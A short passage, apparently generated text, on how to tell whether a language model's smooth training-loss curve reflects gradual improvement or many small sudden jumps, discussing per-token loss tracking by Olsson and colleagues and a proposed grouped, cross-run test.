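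A smooth curve could equally come from 1,000 patterns that all improve gradually. Researchers need to follow predictions separately to tell gradual improvement from many small jumps. Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on 10,000 individual tokens at each checkpoint, then summarised the results with the two directions that captured the most variation. This summary is good at showing changes shared by many tokens, but it could miss thousands of small, unrelated jumps.

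A better test would group tokens that depend on the same pattern, such as closing a bracket or completing a particular name, and measure how long each group's loss takes to fall. If most groups improve within a few hundred steps while the total loss takes 100,000 steps to fall, the smooth total curve is mostly an average of sudden drops. Researchers should choose the groups in one training run and test them in another, because a search through thousands of noisy curves will find some sudden drops by chance.
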